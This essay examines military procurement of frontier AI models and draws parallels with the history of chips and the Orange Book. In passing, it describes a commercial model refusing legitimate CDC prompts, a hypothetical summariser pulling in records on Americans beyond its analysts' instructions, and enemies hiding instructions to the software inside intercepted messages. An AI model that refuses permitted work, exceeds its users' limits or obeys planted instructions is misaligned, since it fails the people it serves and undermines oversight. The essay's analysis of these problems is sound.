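# Who steers frontier AI when militaries must buy it rather than build it

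## What buying frontier AI involves

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies, usually called labs, train these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of their customers are businesses and private subscribers, and defence is a small part of their sales. Armed forces buy the same models, or closely related ones, instead of building their own. The fullest public record of such purchases comes from the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

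Suppose an intelligence unit receives several hundred reports a day, in four languages, and wants a model to reduce them to two pages by morning. Such uses are now ordinary. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) lists rapid intelligence analysis among the military jobs that commercial language models do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists it first among the US military's uses of the company's model, Claude, along with operational planning and cyber operations (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). But the lab trained its model mainly for office workers and programmers. The model may refuse to process a page stamped secret or to discuss a weapon. It may also merge three conflicting sources into one confident paragraph, which is dangerous in a threat assessment, even if it would be tolerable in a sales memo.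 The unit's commanders would like to change all of this, but what they can change depends on how the lab made the model and on what exactly they bought.

### How a lab makes a model

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which at first produce nonsense. In pretraining, the lab has the model predict the next word fragment in text such as web pages, books and computer code. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights to make the right answers slightly more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned a great deal about the world and can continue any text plausibly, but it has not been trained to behave in a particular way. Pretraining can occupy a data centre for months, and a lab has little reason to repeat it for one small customer.

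Post-training turns the result into a product. The lab trains the model further on example answers, on ratings of its answers by people or other models, and on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test. Most of the behavior that users notice, including when the model refuses, comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is post-training on narrower material, often for one customer, and it costs far less than pretraining.

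At release, the lab adds controls around the finished model. It writes standing instructions that precede every conversation. It may also run classifiers, smaller models that scan inputs and outputs and can block an exchange. It publishes a usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do. Then it replaces the model, often quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, which came close to it at coding, twelve days later, according to Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety* (2026).

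| Step | What the lab decides | What a military buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data, size, method | Almost nothing |
| Post-training | What the model refuses, how it handles doubt | Ask for a variant; supply data and feedback |
| Release | Classifiers, usage policy, where the model runs | Negotiate terms; add its own instructions; test before use |
| Replacement | When a new version arrives and the old one ends | Hold back an update where it controls the network; change supplier |

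Military customers have had a visible effect on post-training. Anthropic used feedback from US national security agencies to build a separate set of models for them, called Claude Gov. Anthropic says these models "refuse less" when working with classified material and perform better in the languages and dialects that intelligence work needs. This is the seller's own description and includes no figures, but a civilian agency's experience supports it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

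Beyond asking for a fix, the Pentagon has also sought AI that rarely refuses requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in contract papers that the government released after a lawsuit. OpenAI replied that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer first told Biddle that the document was the signed version, but withdrew that statement hours later. Whether or not the signed contract includes the clause, OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for it.

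Fortune (2026) compared a military that wants to fine-tune a model on secret files to a law firm or drug company that wants one trained on its most sensitive documents. Such training is difficult because the weights absorb whatever the model trains on, and the model cannot reliably restrict each fact to the users allowed to see it. The usual workaround is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model the relevant documents with each question.

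### Commissioning a system and buying access to one

A military that commissions a system begins with a requirement, a document that sets out what the system must do, in what conditions, and how often it may fail. Contractors bid, and the winner designs the system to meet the requirement. The military's engineers review the design at fixed points and can send it back. The developer tests the result, and then soldiers or analysts test it in something like field conditions. If it passes, the government formally accepts it. The contract also settles who owns the design, or at least which drawings and software the government may give another firm for repairs and upgrades. After acceptance, changes need formal approval.

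Real programmes are less orderly than this, and militaries have sometimes signed away design rights they later needed. But the buyer still has several chances to refuse. If the intelligence unit had commissioned its summariser, it could have required every sentence of a summary to cite the report it came from, and rejected any system whose summaries didn't.

By the time a buyer purchases a commercial model, most chances to shape it have passed. The lab has chosen the training data, settled the design and run the tests it thought worthwhile. It keeps ownership of the model and often the weights too. (A buyer who wants to hold and retrain the weights can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download.) The buyer is left to negotiate access, which can take quite different forms.

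OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement for classified work in which the model runs only in the cloud, within safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. Anthropic, by contrast, has no direct view of what military users do with Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. The court called Anthropic's usage policy for military users "a purely contractual limit".

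Updates follow the same split. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* that Anthropic told an appeals court it has no "kill switch" for a deployed model and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. So the Pentagon can check an update before it takes effect, if it has the staff and time. Under OpenAI's terms, OpenAI can revise its classifiers while the system is in use. That may catch a new form of misuse within hours, but the summariser could also start blocking reports on chemical weapons without anyone in the unit having changed anything.

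Time is a problem in either case. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon allowed for its 2025 contracts with the labs. She added that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing. Even a fully staffed office would struggle, because by the end of a year-long field test the lab would have replaced the model, perhaps several times.

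### Robustness, alignment and assurance

People in this debate often say "safe" when they mean one of three things. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as specified under unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attack. Alignment is how well a model pursues the aims and respects the limits that its developers and legitimate users intend. Assurance is evidence, from tests, analysis or inspection, that a system meets a requirement.

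A summariser could be robust and still not follow its users' instructions. Its summaries might stay accurate even when it is given smudged scans, or intercepted messages in which an enemy has hidden instructions to the software. But it might also pull in records on Americans because they make for a fuller summary, even though the analysts told it to use only foreign reporting. If nobody had tested for this, nobody would know. Anthropic raised a similar worry with the Pentagon, that Claude in a surveillance role could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

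A different model might be well aligned but fragile. It uses only the permitted files and tries to do exactly what the analysts want, but when it processes a dialect that barely appeared in its training data, it reports a withdrawal as an advance. If nobody tested it on that dialect, the unit has no assurance either.

Assurance can exist without the other two because it always applies to a particular requirement. In August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both had cleared Impact Level 5, the top authorisation for computing environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. That clearance is evidence of secure hosting, and it would be just as valid for a model that regularly made up content in its summaries and ignored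 its instructions.

### The contracts of July 2025 and the route to the user

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a spending ceiling of $200 million. CDAO (2025) called the policy behind them "commercial-first". OpenAI's contract began with $1.9 million, about 1% of the ceiling, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

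The Anthropic and OpenAI awards are "other transaction agreements" for prototypes. Pentagon officials write the terms for each deal instead of using the standard federal ones, so they have to identify and negotiate any safety protections the Pentagon wants. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says these agreements can attract companies that might otherwise avoid defence work but risk weakening oversight of costs. A successful prototype can lead to a production agreement of the same type or to a standard contract.

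A lawsuit by The Intercept made public more than 400 pages of the paperwork, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes deals that go well beyond a software licence. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and all four accepted a two-way exchange of information. They also agreed to forecast the risks of their own coming models to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf objected that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should make the forecasts. Her objection is reasonable, but outsiders would have trouble forecasting the risks of a model that only the lab has seen.

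The contracts fall between commissioning a system and buying one off the shelf. Anthropic said it would develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data" for uses the Pentagon would help choose. The military can specify a good deal about how the model is adapted, but the lab made the underlying model for general use.

Other companies also handle much of the delivery. Claude became the first frontier model on US classified networks through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to militaries, and Amazon Web Services, which supplies the computing (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Military and intelligence agencies have used Claude this way since November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. CDAO listed further routes in 2025, including Ask Sage,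 which powers an Army workspace for language models, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and operations.

An analyst who wants the summariser to behave differently may thus have to ask a platform company, which asks the lab. The lab's contract terms also reach the military through the platform company. The district court noted that it was the Pentagon's platform partners who agreed to Anthropic's military usage policy. The platform also limits what the user gets. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil users could not build agents or connect a model to an inbox.

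Intermediaries make it easier to swap one model for another. The Pentagon began moving its classified work to other suppliers after it fell out with Anthropic over the usage policy, a dispute on which two federal courts have since ruled in opposite directions. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said in September 2026 that about 90% had moved, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. He called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, given how often the leading one changes. By then the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) counted eight companies in the agreements for classified networks announced that May, and complained that the Pentagon had released virtually no details of the terms. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complains more broadly that the public still lacks even basic facts about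 which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe they are. Any account of what the military has obtained from the labs therefore relies on announcements, leaks and court papers.

These arrangements raise two questions. The first is whether the military that uses a frontier model or the lab that makes it can impose safety requirements on it, or whether each needs the other's consent. The second is whether defence demand draws a lab's own money and researchers towards robustness or away from alignment. The answers need not match. The Pentagon could win every contract clause it asks for without changing the labs' main research, if they satisfy it with a cheap variant for one customer. It could also win none and still interest a lab's researchers in hostile inputs and rare dialects that they would otherwise have ignored. Earlier technologies offer a comparison for the first question, because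 semiconductors and satellite navigation had military buyers before civilian ones (spin-off), while frontier models have moved from civilian markets into military use (spin-on).

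## Spin-off and spin-on

Spin-off is the movement of technology from military into civilian use. An armed force pays to develop something, or buys the first examples, and companies later sell it, or something built with the same know-how, to civilians. In spin-on, companies develop a technology for civilian customers and armed forces adopt it later, with or without changes. Borrus and Zysman (1990), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, treated them as rival ways of producing advanced technology, in which either specialist contractors make small batches for weapons programmes or consumer companies make millions of units for shops.

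The direction matters to a military buyer because whoever pays for the early development usually decides what the product has to do.

People often use other, overlapping terms interchangeably with these. One is "dual-use", which describes what a thing can do, whoever developed it. US law, as quoted by the Potomac Institute, a policy research group, applies the term to products, services and processes "capable of meeting requirements for military and non-military application". In *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues*, White, Bell and colleagues (1996) cited soldering as a dual-use process and aircraft engines as a dual-use product. They added that a dual-use item may have only military users, for instance because it costs too much for anyone else. Such an item could spin off into civilian use, although it has not done so.

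In a commercial off-the-shelf purchase, the military buys a product as the company already sells it. Spin-on is broader and also includes products like Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained specially for national security agencies.

Civil-military integration is a way of organising production. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995, defined it as sharing fixed costs by using common technologies, processes, labour and facilities. A factory that builds truck engines and tank engines on the same line is integrated. If an army buys a finished civilian truck and hires a separate contractor to armour it, that is a spin-on with hardly any integration.

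### Stowsky's argument

Jay Stowsky's *From Spin-Off to Spin-On*, a paper from the early 1990s, argued that the spin-off model no longer worked for the United States. Borrus and Zysman, citing Stowsky, explained the industrial reasons. After the Second World War, the government paid for science and early development, the armed forces bought the first products at premium prices, and civilian versions followed. Jet engines, microelectronics and computers benefited from this arrangement. But by the late 1980s, camcorders and compact disc players needed parts as advanced as those in weapons. The ball bearings in a video camera, for example, were as precise as those in a missile guidance system.

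Consumer companies could spread their development costs over millions of units. They also had to keep prices low without giving up reliability, since a chip that controls a car's brakes must not fail. Car makers paid roughly a tenth of what defence contractors paid for similar chips. Consumer companies moved faster too. Ralph Gomory, formerly IBM's chief scientist, pointed out that a firm with a two-year development cycle gets the same science to market a year before a firm with a three-year cycle, and can do so again with each new cycle. Weapons programmes took so long that their electronics were often two generations old.

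Military sponsorship could also steer a technology in a direction that didn't suit civilian users. The US Air Force paid to develop numerically controlled machine tools, which follow computer instructions to cut metal, because it needed them for advanced aircraft. Their programming language was too complex for most commercial workshops. Japanese firms then took the cheap end of the market and German firms the expensive end.

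Stowsky's *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains why officials keep repeating this mistake even when they set out to help both sectors. The Pentagon ran two large dual-use programmes in the 1980s, one for fast chips and one, the Strategic Computing Program, for advanced computing. Both had moderate success in adapting commercial technology for military use, but some manufacturers ended up running separate production lines for the military versions. Stowsky traced this to how officials have to justify a defence budget. They need to show that industry would not have done the work without them, and the easiest way is to point to a feature that only the military wants. If they back something the market wants anyway, critics call it a waste of public money.

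The Clinton administration's Technology Reinvestment Project, launched in 1993, tried to avoid this by requiring companies to pay at least half the cost and by accepting the direction the market was already taking. Stowsky thought it was better designed, but he saw it coming under the same pressure.

Borrus and Zysman's fear that the United States would become dependent on Japanese electronics firms has dated, since American chip makers were regaining market share by the early 1990s. The claim about the direction of technology transfer has held up better. Carrillo (2018), in *Commercial Dual-Use Technologies in Defense Acquisition Reform*, noted that the combined research budgets of the Pentagon's five largest contractors would not have ranked among those of the world's top 20 industrial spenders.

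### The integrated circuit

The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on a single chip, is the standard example of a spin-off, but the military did not invent it. Bell Labs produced the transistor in 1947 while looking for better telephone equipment. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first integrated circuit on 28 August 1958 without government funding, although he knew the armed services wanted smaller electronics. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, recounts that the Army, Navy and Air Force each had its own miniaturisation programme at the time, and that Kilby's device fitted none of them.

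Government agencies were the customers instead. IBM, then the largest private buyer of semiconductors, left integrated circuits out of its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile's guidance system. Each Apollo computer used about 4,000 circuits, and according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the programme used 200,000 at $20 to $30 apiece. By 1965 Minuteman was the bigger customer.

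| Year | US shipments ($ million) | Government share (Slomovic) | Government share (Mowery) | Government purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | – | 15 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | – | 35 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | 55% | 57 or 43 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | – | 78 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | – | 98 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | – | 115 |
| 1969 | 413 | – | 36% | about 149 |
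| 1974 | 1,204 | – | 20% | about 241 |
| 1978 | 2,080 | – | 10% | about 208 |

The later figures come from Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. Slomovic's yearly series comes from John Tilton's 1971 study, which estimated the first three years. The two sources disagree about 1965, but both show the government going from sole customer to minority customer in about five years. "Government" here includes NASA and other civilian agencies, so the military's share was smaller. Government purchases, shown in the last column and not adjusted for inflation, grew about fiftyfold between 1962 and 1978. The government lost its dominance because other customers' purchases grew much faster.

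Even at the start, the government dominated only this one product. The government's share of all semiconductor sales, including single transistors, peaked at 48% in 1960.

### How military orders shaped the chip

Mowery compares the prospect of a large procurement contract to a prize. The armed services made it clear that they would pay well for light, low-power electronics that could survive heat and radiation. Texas Instruments then spent its own money finding out how to make them. A prize leaves the choice of method to the competitors, which helped because all three services had backed the wrong one. The prize also reached companies that research grants missed. In 1959, new firms received 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of sales.

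Military demand worked only partly like a prize, because the Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make circuits after Kilby's demonstration, and the government made progress payments to suppliers before delivery. Still, a 1977 MIT study that Slomovic quotes found that "substantially none" of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defence-sponsored projects. This fits the view of Scheffran (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, that people have exaggerated military spin-offs, at least if a spin-off means an invention, but the history of the market does not fit that view.

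Large orders made chips cheaper. Tilton found that every doubling of cumulative output cut the cost of making early chips by 20% to 30%. After four doublings, when the factory has made 16 times as many, a chip that first cost $25 to make costs about $10 if each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, and about $6 if it cuts the cost by 30%. Manufacturers made the expensive early units for missiles and spacecraft, and civilian customers bought later, when costs had fallen. By 1969 computer makers were buying 44% of integrated circuits, more than the government.

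The military also required a second source, meaning another American company able to make an identical part, so that one supplier's problems would not delay a weapon. To comply, firms exchanged designs and enough manufacturing know-how for the parts to match. This spread the technology through the industry much faster than its inventors would have chosen.

Military requirements also helped make silicon the basic material of chips, including those sold to civilians. Early transistors used germanium, which did not work across the full range of temperatures the military specified. Silicon did, but it was harder to purify. Military demand helped sustain work on silicon until manufacturers had solved the problems, and in 1966 production of silicon devices overtook that of germanium devices.

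### The Minuteman reliability programme

Minuteman missiles sat in underground silos, ready to launch at short notice. Some of their guidance parts, such as gyroscopes, needed hours to warm up, so much of the electronics had to run continuously, possibly for years. Autonetics, the contractor that built the guidance system, started a programme in late 1959 to make the components reliable enough for this. Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (2000), a reprint of a 1960 report, gives the target as about 100 times the reliability of existing parts.

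The target was so high because a system with thousands of parts can be unreliable even when each part is good. Suppose a guidance system has 4,000 parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, and any single failure disables it. The system would have about a 33% chance of failing within the year. If the parts were 100 times better, the chance would be about 0.4%.

Autonetics stationed specialists at each component manufacturer's plant to watch how the manufacturer worked. It gave every component a serial number and kept a record of how it had been made. When a part failed, engineers could look up its history and find other parts with the same history. The programme began with ordinary components, before the Air Force had chosen integrated circuits, so the chip makers who joined Minuteman II entered a supply chain that already worked this way.

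Few customers can put their own inspectors on a supplier's factory floor. Minuteman orders were large enough to make it worth a supplier's while.

### When commercial demand took over

By the 1970s military-specification chips had often fallen behind commercial ones in performance, although they still tolerated more heat and vibration. Civilian products changed quickly while military programmes ran slowly, and chip companies had also lost interest in military work. According to Slomovic, this was because the military wanted chips that worked across a wider range of temperature and radiation, imposed a strict reliability programme, and expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as the weapon stayed in service. A chip company could build a business on such demands in 1962, but by the late 1970s it could decline them and sell to computer makers instead.

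The Pentagon tried to regain its lead in chip technology by funding the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme, which began around 1980. The programme was planned to take six years and cost a little over $200 million, but it took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery judges that it failed to meet its objectives. Slomovic, writing while it was still running, found that the chips had met the targets for the first phase but that hardly anyone used them. Managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk an untried and expensive part, and only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving cards with the new chips at the time.

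Several commercial manufacturers never bid, partly because the Pentagon restricted civilian use of the results to keep them from the Soviet Union. Intel refused to take part from the beginning and developed a processor with more than a million transistors on its own. The companies that did take part invested about $300 million of their own money, then ended up drafting rules for when they could sell what they had made. According to a summary by SSTI, Stowsky later came to believe that countries protect themselves better by sharing dual-use technology than by shielding it.

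By 1987 the Pentagon was subsidising the civilian chip industry. It paid about half the budget of Sematech, a research consortium of American chip companies, on the grounds that military orders alone could no longer sustain a national chip industry. The companies worked on manufacturing methods for products of every kind and did not produce a special military chip.

In the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), a memo dated 29 June, Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to buy with performance specifications, which state what a product must do and leave the design to the supplier. If that was impractical, they were to use a non-government standard, such as one written by an industry association. They could use a military specification only "as a last resort", with a waiver signed by a senior official. Perry made an exception for the naval nuclear reactor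 program, whose director kept the right to choose the specifications.

The old system had grown to about 31,000 specifications and standards, according to the Clinton White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*. They included an Army cookie recipe more than a dozen pages long. Perry told reporters he had seen many chips that cost a few dollars in the commercial version and $10 or $20 in the military version. The Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* also quoted his estimate that the change would save $700 million a year on electronic systems alone.

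GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) noted that the Pentagon had already spent more than 20 years trying to rely less on military specifications, with modest success. Perry required managers to get permission to use a military specification, whereas previously they had needed permission to depart from one.

The memo also told the services to cut back direct inspection. They had been testing products during development and production, and were now to rely more on the supplier's process controls, the checks that keep a factory's output consistent. This was sensible enough for products made by the million, because civilian customers would run into a fault long before it reached a missile.

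### Three technologies that fit badly

The internet, satellite navigation and satellite launch all began with military money, but none of them developed the way the chip did. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET. Mowery describes the internet as the outcome of federal programmes that linked university and industrial researchers across the country. Defence research spun off into civilian use, but no big military order for a finished product drove the price down for everyone else, as Minuteman did for chips.

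*U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century*, a 2020 thesis, lists GPS among the technologies that came out of military innovation. The receivers in phones and cars are a spin-off, but the US armed forces still run the satellites, and civilians use the signal for free. A military that keeps the infrastructure can keep control of the specification, even when nearly all the users are civilians.

Rockets began as weapons, and the first satellites rode on converted missiles. The Pentagon now buys launches from companies that also carry commercial satellites, above all SpaceX, which makes launch a spin-on. The case is mixed, because NASA contracts supported SpaceX before it had much of a commercial business. Borrus and Zysman compared the relation between military and civilian technology to a pendulum, and launch has moved in both directions. The terms "spin-off" and "spin-on" are more useful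 for describing a particular transfer at a particular time than for labeling a whole technology.

### Where AI fits

Defence agencies paid for a good deal of early AI research. In the 1950s the US Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency supported AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and in the 1980s it ran the Strategic Computing Program that Stowsky criticised. Some of the know-how behind current models therefore comes from research the military funded.

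The money for training large models came mainly from investors, big technology companies and paying customers. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) repeats an estimate that most of the biggest advances in AI over the past thirty years originated in the commercial sector. This understates the role of universities, where much of the work on neural networks began, but fairly describes who built the products. The same paper cites a military application built on a model from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that intended quite different uses. Know-how also passes between the sectors without any sale. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) lists the channels as shared methods, staff, infrastructure and ways of evaluating systems.

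AI's history is thus nearly the reverse of the chip's. Private companies invented the transistor and the integrated circuit, and government agencies bought the first integrated circuits. In AI, government agencies paid for much of the early research, but the first customers for frontier models were private. The chip's pattern gives a buyer more influence over the product. The Pentagon never bought all, or even half, of the frontier models sold in any year, so no lab had to build its methods around a military requirement, as chip makers did when they moved to silicon.

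A minority buyer can still matter if it comes early enough. When IBM was deciding in the 1950s whether to put its 650 computer into full production, it forecast sales of 250 machines, including 50 to the federal government. Mowery recounts that those 50 expected sales influenced the decision, and IBM eventually sold 1,800 machines. But IBM was unsure that there was a market, while AI labs with millions of paying users don't need Pentagon orders to show them that demand exists.

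The comparison with chips after 1970 is closer. Then as now, the military was a small customer of an industry whose products changed faster than a weapons programme could absorb them. A special military version of a model could fall behind, as military-specification chips did, while the supplier's best engineers work for larger customers. The risk is smaller for a model like Claude Gov, because fine-tuning costs far less than a separate production line and the lab can repeat it on each new base model. A military-only model trained from scratch would be much more likely to fall behind.

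Second sourcing only partly carries over to AI. Agreements with several labs protect the Pentagon against losing any one of them. Engineers could swap a second-source chip for the original because the two were electrically identical, but two labs' models will summarise the same report differently, refuse different requests and make different mistakes. The buyer therefore has to test each model in each job.

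The analogy is weakest on the specification. An engineer can write down which output a chip must give for each input, at what voltage and within what temperature range. In 1994, the year of Perry's memo, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions. Anybody could work out the right answers by hand, and nobody disputed that the chip was at fault. An intelligence summary has no single right answer. Two experienced analysts may disagree about whether it gave a doubtful source too much weight, and the next day's reports will raise questions that no specification covered.

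A chip also stays the same after delivery, apart from wear. A military can keep a model's weights unchanged too by declining updates, but the unchanged model can still pass every test and then fail on an unfamiliar document.

This makes Perry's rule hard to apply. A performance specification for the summariser might allow at most one factual error per hundred summaries on a fixed set of reports. The lab could meet it, and the unit would still know little about how the model handled anything outside that set. The unit also can't rely on process controls as a chip buyer can. A stable factory process is good reason to expect the next chip to behave like the last one, but a lab that repeats its training process with more data and a larger model expects the result to behave differently, and sells it on that basis. The Pentagon had already tried to set binding software requirements while its share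 of the computer market was shrinking, through a security standard known as the Orange Book and a programming language called Ada.

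## The Orange Book and Ada, two standards set by a minority buyer

By the late 1960s the US armed forces wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computer. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly moved ordinary cargo and passengers, but it occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It wanted one mainframe to handle both kinds of mission, and it wanted staff without security clearances to be able to use it. In 1970 a Pentagon task force reported that the technology of the day couldn't keep secret data from those users.

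The Pentagon first planned to commission a solution. A 1972 Air Force study proposed research that would lead to a specification, which suppliers would then build to. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner finds it surprising that the study did not discuss computer companies that sold to a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many. Funding for the main project collapsed in 1976.

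Steve Walker, who handled computer security policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, then offered those companies a bargain. The Pentagon would publish security criteria, companies would build ordinary commercial products to meet them, and the government would evaluate the results. Agencies would buy from a public list of evaluated products. The evaluations were free, according to Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*. Schaefer helped write the criteria as chief scientist of what became the National Computer Security Center, a new part of the National Security Agency (NSA).

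The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria came out in August 1983. People called it the Orange Book because its cover was orange.

### From D to A1

The Orange Book sorted systems into seven classes. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reprints the official summaries of these classes. The examples below are the ones the authors had in mind in a 1982 draft.

| Class | What a system needed | Example from the draft |
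|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; it had failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | Unix |
| C2 | Individual logins, a log of security events, no access to leftover data | RACF, IBM's add-on for mainframes |
| B1 | Labels on data, and mandatory access control | Honeywell's GCOS, modified |
| B2 | Mandatory control over everything, based on a formal security model | Multics |
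| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | A planned redesign of Multics |
| A1 | The functions of B3, plus formal verification of the design | Honeywell's SCOMP |

Classes C1 and C2 rely on discretionary access control, in which a file's owner decides who else may read it. From B1 upwards, the system also enforces mandatory access control. Every file has a label such as "secret", every user has a clearance, and the operating system stops users from reading files above their clearance, even if the owner would allow it. It also stops a program that is working with secret files from writing to a file that people with lower clearances can read.

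The rule about writing defends against Trojan horses. Suppose an analyst with a secret clearance installs a calendar program that contains hidden code. The program runs with the analyst's permissions, so under discretionary control it can copy a secret report into a file that everyone can open. Mandatory control blocks the copy, but it also stops an analyst who has been reading secret reports from adding a lunch date to a shared calendar.

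Schaefer had already seen how much this annoyed people. A system the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and soon nobody else could read the file.

The higher classes also demanded more assurance. An A1 system had no features beyond those of a B3 system, but its developers had to supply much stronger evidence that the design was correct. The National Research Council compared such systems to two painted picnic tables that look identical, although only one is made of pressure-treated timber.

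Some experts wanted separate sets of features and assurance requirements, from which each developer would pick the ones its product would be evaluated against. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, argued that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but can't judge competing technical designs, so they needed a short ranked list. Schell won the argument, and Schaefer still thinks that was the right outcome.

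### What the vendors built

The Center expected companies to start at C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military really wanted. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". Lipner's table of completed evaluations gives these totals for 1984 to 1998:

| Class | Evaluations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 1% |
| C2 | 32 | 42% |
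| B1 | 28 | 37% |
| B2 | 6 | 8% |
| B3 | 5 | 7% |
| A1 | 4 | 5% |
| Total | 76 | 100% |

The 15 evaluations at B2 or above covered fewer than 15 products, because several were of new versions of the same system. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system in the mid-1980s, but stopped marketing it and gave it to a consulting company that Walker had founded.

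Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990, when test versions were already running at outside sites. Lipner, who managed the project, says he cancelled it because there was no market. No major vendor tried to build such a system again, and by 2014 the only one buyers could still get was a descendant of SCOMP.

By then the government had lowered its aims. In 1987 the NTISSC, a federal committee on the security of government computers, issued its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, which became known as "C2 by '92". The policy required any shared computer whose users had different permissions to see classified or sensitive data to offer C2 protection within five years. That meant identifying each user, keeping an audit trail, controlling access to data, and preventing one user from retrieving data that another had left behind. Agencies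 could grant themselves exceptions if they explained in writing why compliance would cost too much or disrupt their work.

Vendors completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998. The policy seems to have worked, but late, since 46 of the 76 evaluations came after 1992, with a peak in 1994. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so agencies bought C2 systems more or less by default.

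### Why the higher classes failed

Businesses had little use for mandatory controls because they faced different threats. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the 1991 study, lists typical cases from the files of corporate security officers. In one, an employee with legitimate access to billing records cut certain customers' bills in return for a fee. Labels and clearances don't stop an employee who is allowed to change bills. The officers wanted better logs and better tools for searching them.

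Military users had trouble too. The Naval Research Laboratory tried an email system built on the Orange Book's underlying security model and found it almost unusable. Designers could make such systems workable by exempting certain programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the guarantee the model was meant to provide.

Evaluations were also slow. One member of the Center's staff told the 1991 study's committee, "We don't speed things up." The study estimated that in 1990 the Center was completing about five evaluations a year, and Lipner's table shows only four. Ratings often arrived after the vendor had replaced the product. Sybase spent five years developing a database to B1 requirements and released it in February 1990. The Air Force adopted it and expected to use it for a full year before the Center gave any opinion. Many evaluators had little or no experience of developing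 complex systems, which slowed them further.

The evaluators also kept reinterpreting the criteria. The people who wrote the criteria had used IBM's RACF as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 it received a C1, the only product ever to do so. Lipner recalls that RACF failed to clear old data out of new files, while Schaefer recalls that IBM let customers switch off the audit log.

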